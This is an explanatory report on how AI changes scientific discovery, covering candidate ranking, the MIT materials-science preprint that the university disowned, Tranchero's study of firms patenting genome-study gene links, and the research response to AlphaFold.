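A good ranking of candidates reduces the number of tests a team needs. Suppose 2 of 14 candidates are good, and a team without a ranking tests them in random order until it finds a good one. The 2 good candidates divide the 12 bad ones into three groups: those before the first good one in the order, those between the two, and those after the second. Each group has 4 members on average, so the team needs an average of 5 tests to succeed. In general, the average is the number of candidates plus one, divided by the number of good candidates plus one, which here is (14 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 5. With a perfect ranking, the first test succeeds.

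Now suppose an AI program generates 200 candidates, 4 of them good. The formula gives (200 + 1) / (4 + 1), or about 40 tests. The program has doubled the number of good candidates, but finding the first one takes eight times as many tests. With a perfect ranking, it still takes one test.

An expert who can recognise some of the bad candidates recovers part of the loss:

| Candidates | Good ones | What happens before testing | Average tests to the first success |
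|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | Nothing | 5 |
| 200 | 4 | Nothing | 40 |
| 200 | 4 | Expert rejects half of the bad ones | 21 |
| 200 | 4 | Expert rejects 90 percent of the bad ones | 5 |
| 200 | 4 | Expert rejects 90 percent of the bad ones and, by mistake, 2 good ones | 7.5 |
| Any number | At least 1 | Perfect ranking | 1 |

She has to throw out nine in ten of the false candidates just to bring the team back to where it was with 14. A good judge saves more tests when a program produces more candidates, and this is the strongest reason to think AI makes expertise in evaluation more valuable.

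The example leaves out some advantages of a larger pool. The best of 4 good candidates will often be better than the best of 2, and a company that wants several successes benefits from having more good candidates to find. Many programs also rank what they generate, and the arithmetic is the same whether a chemist or a computer does the ranking. The case for using a chemist depends on whether she knows something that the program's scores leave out. The data on drug targets help answer that question.

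False candidates also cost more when tests are slow. If each test takes years, a company can't wait for one drug to fail before trying the next, so it tests several at once and pays for all of them. Agrawal and colleagues show that quick tests make it worthwhile to try candidates one at a time and stop at the first success. Each result can also improve the predictions before the next test. Some laboratories are trying to automate the whole cycle, so that a program proposes an experiment, a robot runs it and the result is used to update the program. In such a system, it can be worth testing an unlikely candidate from a poorly understood part of the search space simply to learn from it. Failed experiments have already produced a lot of useful data of this kind, but much of it stays in scientists' notebooks because journals prefer to publish successes.

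### Hassabis's three conditions

A good ranking requires a good predictor, and building one is easier for some problems than for others. Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture, gave three conditions that make a problem suitable for AI:

1. The search space is huge.
2. There is a clear objective, a score that the program can try to improve.
3. There are plenty of data, or an accurate simulator that can produce them, or both.

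Protein folding meets all three conditions. A typical protein could in principle take about 10 to the power of 300 shapes, and trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold within milliseconds, so some regularities must guide them towards the right shape, and a program can learn these. The objective is clear because laboratories have measured the shapes of many proteins, and a program can calculate how far its predictions are from those measurements. Biologists needed the average error to be less than the width of an atom. The data were about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

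Agrawal and colleagues add a fourth condition, that existing methods of prediction are poor. Protein folding also met this condition, because the best programs had made little progress in the decade before AlphaFold. Agrawal and colleagues use the name *Hassabis hypothesis* for the claim that many problems meet the conditions and cannot be solved in other ways. In 2023 they wrote that AlphaFold might be a fluke. The mathematical results of 2026 make that unlikely, since proving theorems also fits the conditions. There are endless possible proofs, Lean supplies the objective, and a program can generate its own practice problems.

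Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, compares designing a computer chip with searching for a drug. AI can arrange and connect billions of transistors in hours, a job that used to take months. Engineers still decide what the chip is for and what its overall architecture should be.

A problem with a lot of data may still not meet the third condition. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to train a program that looks for metal-organic frameworks able to capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics doubted that the suggested materials would bind the gas properly, and one wished that the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that they had wanted to try out better techniques, not to identify new materials conclusively. Even so, a program that learns from simulations is unreliable where the simulations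 differ from the real material.

Choosing a research question easily meets the first condition, since the number of possible questions is unlimited. It fails the second because nobody has a good way to score a question. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, so a program that aimed for citations would favour fashionable topics, and a question's real value may take decades to appear. Choosing a question also mostly fails the third condition. The historical record includes a few great questions but very few of the bad ones that scientists considered and dropped, and nobody can simulate the next fifty years of a science to see which questions proved valuable.

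Hassabis agrees. In a conversation with Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he calls asking the right question "the hardest part of science" and says today's systems can't do it.

### Programs that suggest questions

Economists have avoided part of this difficulty by giving a program a narrower objective that it can measure, such as predicting a decision. They then look for patterns in its predictions that existing theories don't explain.

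Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a deep-learning network to predict whether North Carolina judges would jail defendants before trial, using only the defendants' mug shots. The face alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. The network's predictions did not show which features of the face mattered.

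The researchers used a second program to alter the photographs gradually, so that the network rated each defendant more likely to go free. They showed people the original and altered faces side by side and asked them to name the difference. According to Bocconi University, more than 30 percent of participants said one face looked better groomed. The other difference that stood out was a fuller face. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that neither demographic characteristics such as race nor existing psychological research explains these features, and that experts did not already know about them.

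The result is a pair of hypotheses that still have to be tested. A well-groomed defendant may also have a steadier job or a better lawyer, and the judge may be responding to that. The program could produce the face of a defendant whom a judge would probably release, but human viewers had to put the difference into words before anyone could study it.

Mullainathan and another economist, Ashesh Rambachan, automated a different starting point for research. Peirce thought that inquiry begins with a surprising fact, and a fact surprises only someone who expects something else. In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024), the expectation comes from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, in which people value a gamble by multiplying the worth they place on each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

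The French economist Maurice Allais found a famous exception to expected utility theory in the 1950s. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so anyone who follows the theory should choose the same way both times.

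Allais found his exception by thinking hard about the theory. Mullainathan and Rambachan train a network to predict how people choose between gambles, then have a program search for sets of choices in which the predicted behaviour contradicts the theory. One gamble it found pays 4.23, 4.31 or 9.15, with chances of 70, 2 and 28 percent, which a theorist would be unlikely to think of. When the researchers gave such problems to people, only about 7 percent of respondents violated the theory on gambles with three possible payoffs, and some of them may have misread the problem.

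A scientist still has to decide which anomalies deserve an explanation. Researchers also had to supply the theory for the program to contradict. Agrawal and colleagues compare judging the anomalies to using a microscope. The philosopher Ian Hacking observed that people learn through practice to tell a real structure from a flaw in the slide or the lens. Scientists similarly have to learn which machine-made anomalies come from the data and which come from quirks of the network.

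Both procedures raise α, the chance of coming up with a question, and need a lot of data about the behaviour being studied. They would have been of little use to Einstein in 1907, when he had almost no anomalies to work from.

### How long judgment will stay human

Agrawal and colleagues give reasons for the working assumption that judgment will remain a human task for about ten years, though the model's arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

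The first is tacit knowledge. Polanyi argued that when people grasp a whole, such as a face or a promising combination of ideas, they rely on many details they are only dimly aware of. A chemist who suspects that a molecule is toxic may be drawing on hundreds of half-remembered molecules, and a programmer can't encode a rule that the chemist can't state. This helps explain why early AI, which relied on rules people had written down, disappointed its makers.

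The argument is much weaker against programs that learn. Agrawal and colleagues admit that a deep-learning network might hold the same unspoken knowledge in its weights and be just as unable to explain its choices. Hassabis calls intuition the implicit knowledge that a brain gains from experience, and thinks an AI system could eventually model it. The chemist may still have better experience, because she remembers failed reactions that nobody published. A program can learn from those only if somebody records them.

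The second reason is that judgment matters most where data are scarce. Prediction programs work best when a new case lies between cases they have already seen. Robson had no similar crystals to learn from when he guessed that his ions and molecules would arrange themselves neatly. A program trained on the chemistry of the time would probably have predicted the tangle that most chemists expected. This reason is stronger than the first, but it applies when a field is new, and most scientists work in fields that already have data.

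Agrawal and colleagues also mention Polanyi's view that scientists guess well partly because they lose time, money and reputation when they guess badly. This is their least convincing reason, since developers can penalise a program for bad guesses during training.

Agrawal and colleagues note how quickly the gap between AI and people has been closing. On the ARC puzzles, the best models scored no more than about 9 percent in early 2024, and by the end of that year o3 had reached 87.5 percent using a very large amount of computing. Scores fell back to the low single digits on a harder version released in 2025, but by January 2026 the best system had reached 54.2 percent, against 60 percent for a typical person. They still expect a gap to remain across the whole range of things that people judge well.

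Part of their account is already out of date for mathematics. In March 2026 they wrote that researchers would still have to supply the high-level intuition that guides a program through the enormous number of possible proofs. Seven months later, most results in OpenAI's October release needed only a single prompt. Mathematics fits Hassabis's conditions best, so this tells us less about biology, where a program can't check its own guesses. But it shows that "ten years" may be far too long for some fields, even if it is right for others.

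If programs learn to judge as well as experts do, the search will still work as the model describes, and all four factors could rise, but experts would lose the advantage shown in the table above. Agrawal and colleagues also worry that if a program forms the hypotheses and chooses among them, the fullest account of how a part of the world works may exist only inside the program, and scientists may understand only fragments of it.

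## The disowned MIT study of a materials lab

In the search model, a person who can spot bad candidates becomes more valuable as programs produce more candidates. For about six months, many economists believed that a study had measured this effect among working scientists. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the author had been a doctoral student, disowned the study. This report treats its results only as his claims, not as evidence.

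### What the preprint claimed

Aidan Toner-Rodgers posted "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation" as a preprint on the public archive arXiv in November 2024, before it had been peer reviewed. He wrote that a large, unnamed US company had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists. An early news report, The Decoder's *AI-supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams*, listed the company's supposed products as molecular compounds, crystals, glasses and metal alloys for healthcare, optics and manufacturing.

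The tool he described used a graph neural network, a deep-learning program that treats a material as a set of atoms linked by bonds, and was trained by trial and error. A scientist would enter the properties she wanted, the tool would propose recipes, and she would choose which ones to make.

The company had supposedly introduced the tool to its teams in waves, in random order. When the order is random, the teams still waiting show what would have happened without the tool. Comparing a laboratory before and after it adopts AI can mislead, because budgets, staff and projects change too. So can comparing scientists who choose to use AI with those who don't, because the keen ones may already be better researchers.

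Toner-Rodgers claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product prototypes. The most productive tenth of scientists supposedly raised their output by 81 percent, while the bottom third hardly gained. He attributed the gap to skill in evaluating the tool's suggestions, saying that the best scientists threw out the poor ideas and tested the good ones while the others spent their time on false positives.

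Toner-Rodgers also claimed that more than 80 percent of the scientists who used the tool were less happy in their jobs because it had taken over the creative part. In the last month of the study, he reported, the company dismissed or reassigned nearly 10 percent of the scientists in the bottom quarter for judgment, compared with less than 2 percent of the rest.

### Why economists welcomed it

The experiments with customer-support agents and professional writers had measured AI's effect on fairly routine work. Toner-Rodgers seemed to offer the first causal evidence from real research, covering more than a thousand scientists and outcomes that matter to companies, such as patents.

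He claimed that the most knowledgeable scientists gained the most, which also seemed to counter the view that data makes expertise obsolete. If a program's predictions could replace knowledge of a field, the least knowledgeable scientists should have gained the most, as the newest customer-support agents did. His explanation was the one that economists who model discovery as a search would expect.

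A small calculation shows why the study's finding sounded right. Suppose the tool gives two chemists the same 100 recipes, 10 of them good, and each chemist can test 20. The first can't tell good recipes from bad, so she picks at random and finds 2 good ones on average. The second can recognise 60 of the 90 bad recipes, so she picks from the other 40 and finds 5 on average. The tool helps the second chemist more than twice as much, although she is no better at coming up with ideas.

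Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, called the paper "fantastic", according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* (2025). David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, was also impressed. Acemoglu doubted that AI would make workers much more productive, and Autor hoped that it would let people with less training do expert work. The paper's claims did not simply confirm either man's views. In *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal article of November 2025, Dugan and Lahart write that the mixture of results resembled "the messiness of real life".

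Even with sound data, an experiment like this could show that AI raised output, and raised some scientists' output more, but it could not show by itself that good judgment was the reason. The tool was supposed to have been assigned at random, but judgment could not be, and scientists who evaluate well may also have better equipment, easier projects or more helpful colleagues. Any of these could have helped them get more out of the tool.

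### MIT's statement

On 5 January 2025, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, sent Acemoglu and Autor an email questioning the paper. Elkan, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, thought the tool seemed too good for the date the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two US materials companies that employed so many scientists, and he wondered why either would keep such a success secret. Acemoglu and Autor could not settle these questions, and in February they took the matter to MIT's Committee on Discipline.

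MIT published its conclusion on 16 May in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025). The committee had written to arXiv that MIT had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the "veracity" of the research. Privacy law and MIT policy prevented the university from disclosing the outcome of its internal review. MIT said it had acted because the paper was prominent and "to mitigate the effects of misconduct", but it did not describe the misconduct. It added that the author was no longer at the university.

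Acemoglu and Autor issued their own statement on the same page. They had developed concerns about the paper over time and reported them to the university. They went public because the paper was affecting discussions and projections about AI and science even though no journal had published it. They wrote that its findings "should not be relied on in academic or public discussions of these topics".

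MIT also contacted the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal where Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper. According to his website, the journal had already invited him to revise and resubmit it, which usually means referees have raised problems but the editors are still interested.

MIT understood that only an author can ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, and it had told Toner-Rodgers to do so. He had not done so by the date of MIT's statement, so the university asked arXiv itself to mark the paper as withdrawn. A physicist's forum post from the same month is titled *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, but a reader replied that "retracted" was the wrong word and that arXiv had apparently not yet acted on the request. No journal had published the paper, so no journal could retract it. Regardless of its status on arXiv, MIT and the two economists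 who had praised the paper have told readers not to use it.

### What outside scientists noticed

Ben Shindel, who trained as a materials scientist, published the most detailed list of warning signs in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (The BS Detector, 2025), on the day of MIT's statement. Both his title and the physicist's go further than MIT did, but their technical objections don't depend on any claim about the author's conduct.

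Some of the doubts about the study concern the company. Very few US firms could have more than 1,000 people working on materials discovery, since even large research divisions assign only a small share of their staff to it. The paper also describes these scientists as spread fairly evenly across very different fields, from biological materials to alloys, while most companies specialise. Shindel found it strange that a firm would run a huge experiment on its own staff and then give the data to one student starting his doctorate, when it could have published the results itself.

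The physicist doubted that one tool could serve all these fields. Specialists normally use different methods to model ceramics, glasses and polymers (long-chain molecules, such as plastics) because these materials behave so differently. Glasses are especially hard to model.

Toner-Rodgers had also claimed to measure each material's novelty by comparing the positions of its atoms with those in known materials. Specialists find this difficult even for crystals, whose atoms form a repeating pattern that glasses lack. A new alloy will also normally resemble older alloys to a different degree than a new polymer resembles older polymers, so putting both on one scale would require a careful correction. Shindel points out that the paper mentioned none. Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist, had already raised doubts about this definition of novelty when the paper first appeared.

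The measure of quality, which scored a material by how close its properties came to target values, had similar problems. Some properties vary by factors of thousands or millions, so the same distance from the target can be small for one material and large for another. Companies also often want a material that is cheaper, tougher or easier to make, and no single target value captures that.

The results were also more consistent than is usual for large experiments on people at work. Nearly every measure improved, and nearly every improvement was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. The scientists' own reports of how they spent their time fitted the theory too.

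A reader could spot a few of the errors without knowing anything about materials. One table marked an estimate of 0.195 as significant at the 1 percent level, although its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.105. An estimate normally has to be about 2.6 times its standard error to be significant at that level, and this one was less than 1.9 times. Dugan and Lahart compared two earlier drafts and found that the number of research teams fell from 421 in the April 2024 draft to 221 in the September one. The share of idea generation that the tool supposedly performed fell from more than three-quarters to 57 percent.

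Many of these points could have an innocent explanation on their own. Honest researchers can publish misprinted tables and clumsy measures, and a student may have a useful contact at a company. Together, the points justified asking for the raw data and for the company's confirmation. MIT has not said whether any of them influenced its review.

Shindel suspects an economics journal would have published the paper, because its weakest parts were about materials and the journal's referees would have been economists. That is plausible, but nobody can test it. The first effective challenge came from someone who knew machine learning and the industry well enough to find the story odd.

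### How far the figures spread

By the time MIT made its statement, many people had repeated the paper's claims. A witness cited it in testimony to the US Congress in November 2024, and Toner-Rodgers presented it at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar that month. *Nature*, *The Atlantic* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered it. *Aidan Toner-Rodgers*, a Stanford web page about the case, lists two official documents that refer to it: a Congressional Research Service report on generative AI at work, from March 2025, and a European Central Bank article from April. According to the physicist's post, researchers had already cited it dozens of times. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, had also cited it in arguing that AI might match human abilities by 2030.

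The official documents date from before 16 May 2025, so they could not have taken MIT's finding into account. They can still spread the claims, because a writer who takes a figure from a central bank may never look at the preprint behind it. The combination of 44 percent more materials, 39 percent more patents and 81 percent more output for the best scientists is distinctive, so readers can recognize it in later work even without a citation.

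Explanations of the study's results can also keep circulating after the results are discredited. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) appeared about two weeks before MIT's statement and quotes Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. She suggested that the company's scientists were unhappy because they had lost their autonomy and were carrying out a machine's ideas. This may be true of some laboratories, but no reliable data support the reported unhappiness she was explaining. In the same article, Philip Romero, a protein engineer at Duke University, said that satisfaction in his own field had risen since AlphaFold. That is one person's impression, but it doesn't depend on the preprint. The magazine has kept the original text, added an explanation at the top and put an asterisk beside every passage that relies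 on the study.

Economists at MIT have since discussed stricter standards for graduate students' papers, including checks of the raw data. Acemoglu told the Wall Street Journal that people in economics would become "more paranoid".

### What depended on the study

None of the paper's numbers can be relied on, including the less famous ones about job satisfaction and dismissals. The same is true of its claim to have shown, by something close to a randomised trial, that AI speeds up discovery by individual scientists and helps the best evaluators most. Scaling the figures down to allow for exaggeration would not make them reliable, because MIT has no confidence in where the data came from.

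Losing the preprint as evidence doesn't support the opposite conclusion. A tool like the one it described might help good chemists more than poor ones, or help everybody equally, and the study gives no reason to favour either. One reader of the physicist's post found the general direction of the results believable, because companies that sell machine learning to materials firms had reported for about a decade that it cuts the number of experiments needed by 50 to 70 percent. These sellers' claims about their own products help explain why people believed the preprint, but they can't replace it as evidence.

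Other randomised experiments do not fill the gap left by the MIT study. Those with support agents and writers covered jobs in which a bad suggestion does little harm. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), a global field experiment, shows that large randomised experiments are possible in science too. A sound replacement for the MIT study would also need a company willing to confirm that the experiment took place. The researchers would have to measure each scientist's judgment before the tool arrived, so that they did not mistake the tool's effects for skill.

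The model of prioritised search that Agrawal and colleagues published in 2023 did not rely on the preprint. Its conclusions follow from assumptions about probabilities and costs. The model shows why good evaluators could matter, but not how much they matter in practice.

Tranchero's study of drug targets, also from 2023, uses separate data. He compares companies that saw the same genetic predictions but differed in how much they already knew about the gene, so his evidence is about firms' knowledge, not the talent of individual scientists.

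## Evidence from drug targets and protein structures

Drug companies had to choose from long lists of uncertain predictions well before the current wave of AI. Since 2005, geneticists have published studies listing genes that may be involved in a disease, and every company can read them. Tranchero used these studies to test whether companies that already know a gene choose better than companies that don't.

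### Predicting drug targets from DNA

Genes carry the instructions for making proteins, so a company developing a drug for a disease starts by choosing a gene whose protein the drug should affect. People have about 19,000 genes that code for proteins. Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years on average, so choosing the wrong gene is expensive.

Researchers use a genome-wide association study, or GWAS, to find genes that may be involved in a disease. They compare the DNA of people with and without the disease at up to several million positions where people's DNA commonly differs, and test whether any variant is more common among the patients. Because so many tests will produce false matches, geneticists accept only results that chance would produce at most about once in 20 million tests. They then work out which gene each remaining variant probably affects.

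A genome-wide association study (GWAS) uses ordinary statistics rather than deep learning. But much like an AI program that proposes candidates, it gives a company a cheap list with no explanation of why anything on it might work.

Some of these lists have led to treatments. In 2006 a GWAS of 567 patients with inflammatory bowel disease and 571 healthy people pointed to IL23R, then one of the least studied human genes. Biologists later found that it encodes the receptor for a signal that promotes inflammation. Companies then extended ustekinumab and other drugs first developed for the skin disease psoriasis to Crohn's disease.

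Other leads failed. After a 2010 GWAS, several companies began filing patents linking the gene PLA2G7 to heart attacks. GlaxoSmithKline was already working on the idea, and in 2014 it announced that its drug had failed in two clinical trials. The other companies moved on to different genes.

### Deciding which predictions were false

Tranchero's sample covers 1,259 GWASs from 2005 to 2019. Together they introduced 17,965 new links between a gene and a disease, or about 14 per study. He used US patent applications as a sign that a company was investing in a link.

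Software extracted the names of genes and diseases from the full text of each application, because a patent's citation of a GWAS doesn't show which of the 14 links the company is pursuing. In a manual check of 200 patents, at least 95 percent of the extracted names were right, and the software missed fewer than 10 percent. Tranchero could then count the applications for each of 7.2 million possible pairs of a gene and a disease.

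He counted a link as true only if a later GWAS of the same disease found it again. By this test, 84.3 percent of the links were false positives, or about 12 of the 14 in an average study. The test also covers links that no company pursued. If he had judged links by whether they led to drugs, he could not have told whether companies were right to pass on those links or had missed an opportunity.

The classification agrees fairly well with other evidence. Open Targets, a partnership of public bodies and companies, scores each gene-disease pair on the available evidence. Confirmed links were at least twice as likely as others to score in the top tenth.

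Still, 84 percent is a surprisingly high failure rate for results that passed such a strict threshold. One reason is that researchers often attributed a variant to the wrong gene, usually a neighbouring one. In those cases, the region of DNA may matter to the disease even though the named gene does not.

Some links probably failed because the later study was too small. First reports tend to exaggerate effects because researchers report only results that clear the significance threshold, and some clear it with the help of luck. Geneticists call this the winner's curse. A team that relies on the exaggerated figure will recruit too few patients to detect the real, smaller effect. Two Columbia University researchers went through 332 GWAS papers by hand to correct for the winner's curse (Columbia University, 2017).

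Tranchero's count of false positives is probably too high. When he also accepted confirmation from studies of diseases outside his sample, the confirmed share rose from 15.7 to 25.4 percent, which leaves 10 or 11 false links per study. Other researchers also had less time to confirm links that appeared late in the period. But a confirmed link may still offer no way to treat the disease, so there are fewer useful targets than true links.

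### How companies responded

Tranchero compared patenting on the gene-disease pairs in each GWAS with patenting on other pairs, before and after publication. He adjusted for yearly changes in the popularity of each gene and disease. Before publication, patenting on the two groups followed the same trend. Afterwards, the pairs in the GWAS gained 0.164 patent applications a year, which he describes as a rise of 125 percent because the average across all pairs is 0.131.

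The percentage makes the change in behaviour sound larger than it is. The increase is 0.164 applications a year for each linked pair, or about one extra application every six years. Companies may also have patented these pairs more than average beforehand, in which case the pairs' own rate did not double.

Companies were selective in following the lists. Links that later held up gained about 0.55 applications a year, while links that later failed gained about 0.068. But 84.3 percent of links failed, so these still accounted for about 35 percent of the total increase (84.3 percent of 0.068 is 0.057, which is 35 percent of 0.164). Some of the eightfold difference probably arose later, as companies dropped bad targets and confirming studies drew attention to good ones.

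Only the investments in confirmed links led to more highly cited patents. New drugs were too rare for a clear result, although confirmed links led to somewhat more drugs of scientifically novel types.

### Firms that knew the gene and firms that did not

Tranchero counts a firm as having domain expertise in a gene if its scientists had published on that gene before the GWAS appeared. His model predicts that firms without this expertise will invest in more links and choose worse ones.

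Suppose a GWAS suggests seven projects worth 100, 90, 80, 50, 30, 25 and 10, and each costs 40 to try. Firms know the average value of the list but not the value of each project. An expert firm might begin with the projects worth 100, 80 and 90. The remaining four are worth about 29 on average, less than the cost of trying one, so the firm stops with a profit of 150.

A firm with a poorer ranking might begin with the projects worth 100, 30 and 90. Because it missed the one worth 80, the remaining four are worth 41 on average, which is enough to justify trying another. That project is worth 50, and the firm stops with a profit of 110.

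The table gives the number of applications per gene-disease pair per year for the two groups of firms.

| Firms | Average over all pairs | Increase on links that later failed | Increase on links that later held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had published on the gene | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0.135 |
| Had not published on the gene | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.413 |

Firms without expertise reacted more strongly overall. Relative to the average in the first column, their applications rose about a third more than those of expert firms. Their increase on false links was almost four times that of expert firms, whose increase was small enough to be due to chance.

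That comparison exaggerates the value of expertise. Most firms have never published on any given gene, so as a group they file two and a half times as many applications as the expert firms. Relative to the averages in the first column, applications on false links rose by 37 percent among expert firms and 57 percent among the others. By the same calculation that gave 35 percent for all firms, false links made up about 31 percent of the expert firms' increase and 36 percent of the others'. The difference is in the direction Tranchero predicted, but it is modest.

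Another of his tests gives stronger evidence and does not depend on whether a later study confirmed the link. The curators of the GWAS database corrected 9,273 cases in which the original paper had named the wrong gene. Firms without expertise filed an extra 0.145 applications a year on these wrong genes. Firms that had published on the gene did not increase their applications, presumably because they knew enough about what the gene does to doubt that it was involved.

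### Rival explanations

Tranchero found that expert firms concentrated their extra applications on the links with the highest Open Targets scores, while the others invested mostly in links with low scores. Excessive caution about statistical predictions would not have produced this pattern, because it would have made expert firms miss good links as well as avoid false ones.

He also tested whether firm size explained the result, and found the same pattern among small and large firms. Firms might have learned which links to trust from personal contact with the geneticists, so he dropped the studies that companies had co-written or funded, and the results held.

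Firms were less likely to renew patents on false links or go to court over them, which suggests that these patents had little strategic use, such as blocking rivals. Firms also seemed to learn little from their mistakes, since a false link did not lead to better results for the same gene in similar diseases.

Finally, some firms might just be better managed, so Tranchero compared each firm's applications on genes it had published on with its applications on genes it hadn't. A firm filed fewer applications on false links, and more on true ones, when it had published on the gene. The estimated effects are many times larger than the average number of applications per firm and link, so they must come largely from a few firms that patent heavily. Tranchero calls these results suggestive, because firms choose which genes to study.

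The type of expertise mattered too. Firms that had published research applying basic genetics to treatment avoided false links. Experience with clinical research on the gene, or general experience with the disease, did not help. This fits his explanation that understanding how a gene works helps people judge a prediction about it.

The full results come from an October 2023 draft. Tranchero's CV, updated in August 2026, lists a 2025 version that a journal has asked him to revise. His Wharton School faculty page, *Matteo Tranchero*, still lists the study as a working paper, and the abstract there still gives the share of misdirected investment as around one-third.

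Geneticists have since added AI to the method, which creates false positives of a different kind. Some collections of health data include everyone's DNA but only some people's diagnoses, and researchers use AI to fill in the missing diagnoses. According to The Scientist's *AI-Assisted Genome Studies Are Riddled with Errors*, this produced links between four gene variants and type 2 diabetes that an ordinary GWAS did not find. The genes act on a pathway that affects blood sugar only weakly and indirectly, so someone who knew that pathway would have had reason to doubt the links.

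### Laboratory experiments after AlphaFold

AlphaFold's predictions compete more directly with experts, because specialists had been working out protein structures in the laboratory for decades. Google DeepMind released its first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, and a year later its predictions covered almost every known protein. If a prediction were as good as an experiment, specialists should have had fewer structures to solve.

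Hill and Stein looked for a decline in the Protein Data Bank, where scientists must deposit a new structure to publish a paper about it. After removing near-duplicates and coronavirus proteins, they had 61,638 deposits from 2017 to early 2024, and the number did not fall after AlphaFold's release. Leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing papers about new structures at a similar rate. More than 60 percent of the latest deposits used data collected after the release, so biologists were not just finishing old projects.

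Biologists seem to have kept up the number of protein structures they solve without shifting much toward proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. AlphaFold rates its confidence in each prediction from 0 to 100. Among the proteins whose structures biologists solved, the average rating fell by only about one point after AlphaFold's release, compared with a typical spread of more than ten points.

Jerry Qian disagrees in a 2026 working paper that Hill and Stein discuss. He finds that within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists moved away from the proteins that AlphaFold predicts very well, especially where few other scientists had a use for the structure. Both results could be right, because the overall average would hardly change if biologists avoided the best-predicted proteins in each class but did more work on the classes that AlphaFold predicts well. Qian's result suggests that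 predictions do replace some experiments, mainly the ones that would have added least.

Experiments still provide information that the predictions lack. In 2024, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones. About 10 percent of the amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were clearly in the wrong position. AlphaFold also typically predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need to know its shape with a particular molecule attached.

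### Predictions as starting points for experiments

AlphaFold did change how biologists work. About three-quarters of the structures in the sample come from X-ray crystallography, whose last step is to reconstruct the structure from the way a crystal scatters the rays. This step is faster if scientists can start from the known structure of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins must share at least 30 percent of their sequence.

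Before 2021, a biologist studying a protein unlike any solved one had no template for molecular replacement. AlphaFold's predictions can now serve as one. The share of projects using molecular replacement rose from just under 50 percent to about 70 percent for proteins that resembled no earlier structure. It rose by only five to seven points for proteins with close relatives, where more than 90 percent of projects already used the method.

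Crystallographers usually record which template they used. By early 2024, AlphaFold predictions made up more than half of the recorded templates for proteins with no relative whose structure had been solved, compared with about a tenth for other proteins. The change began right after AlphaFold's release and was largest for proteins that had lacked templates, so AlphaFold is very likely the cause.

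It is less clear that biologists became more productive, since easier reconstruction did not noticeably increase the number of structures they deposited. This may be because a template helps only with the last step, and biologists still have to grow the crystals.

### Research on proteins without a known structure

Hill and Stein then looked at scientists who use structures but don't solve them, such as those who study what a protein does in a cell. For these scientists, AlphaFold added little information about proteins whose structures were already in the Protein Data Bank, but its predictions for other proteins were new. If AlphaFold helped their research, the number of papers about previously unsolved proteins should have grown faster than the number about solved ones.

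The sample was 546,646 proteins from a database in which biologists select the important papers on each protein. Before AlphaFold, 8 percent had an experimental structure. Those proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as the rest, so Hill and Stein compared percentage changes. They left out papers about structures.

Research on the two groups of proteins followed similar trends until 2020. From 2022 to 2024, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the solved ones, depending on the method used to count papers that covered several proteins. By 2024, the gap had widened to between 35 and 40 percent.

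This is a relative increase, because the number of recorded papers fell in both groups. In one count it fell by 39 percent for solved proteins and 29 percent for unsolved ones, a relative rise of 16 percent for the unsolved proteins (0.71 / 0.61 = 1.16). The overall fall is probably due largely to the time biologists need to add new papers to the database. The results therefore show that attention shifted towards less-studied proteins, but not that AlphaFold increased total research. Part of the gap could also come from the database's editors adding papers about the two groups at different speeds.

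A prediction can start new research, as one did in the study of fertilisation. The biochemist Andrea Pauli knew that a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold helped her team form the hypothesis that three sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, including Tmem81, which nobody had connected with reproduction. The team then confirmed the hypothesis with experiments.

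Papers about unsolved proteins were about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold in 2024 than papers about solved ones, which suggests that AlphaFold caused at least part of the shift. But only about 2 percent of all the papers cited it, far too few to account for a 35 percent rise unless many scientists use the predictions without citing AlphaFold.

The other check compares research on proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, for which DeepMind made no predictions, with research on slightly longer proteins, for which it did. Research on the longer proteins grew much faster. The estimate for 2024 ranges from twice as much growth to 200 times as much, so it supports the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size.

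### Early drug research

Hill and Stein found no similar shift in drug research. They counted laboratory measurements of how strongly a small molecule acts on a protein, which chemists make early in the search for a drug. Measurements on previously unsolved proteins grew by an estimated 2 percent relative to solved ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

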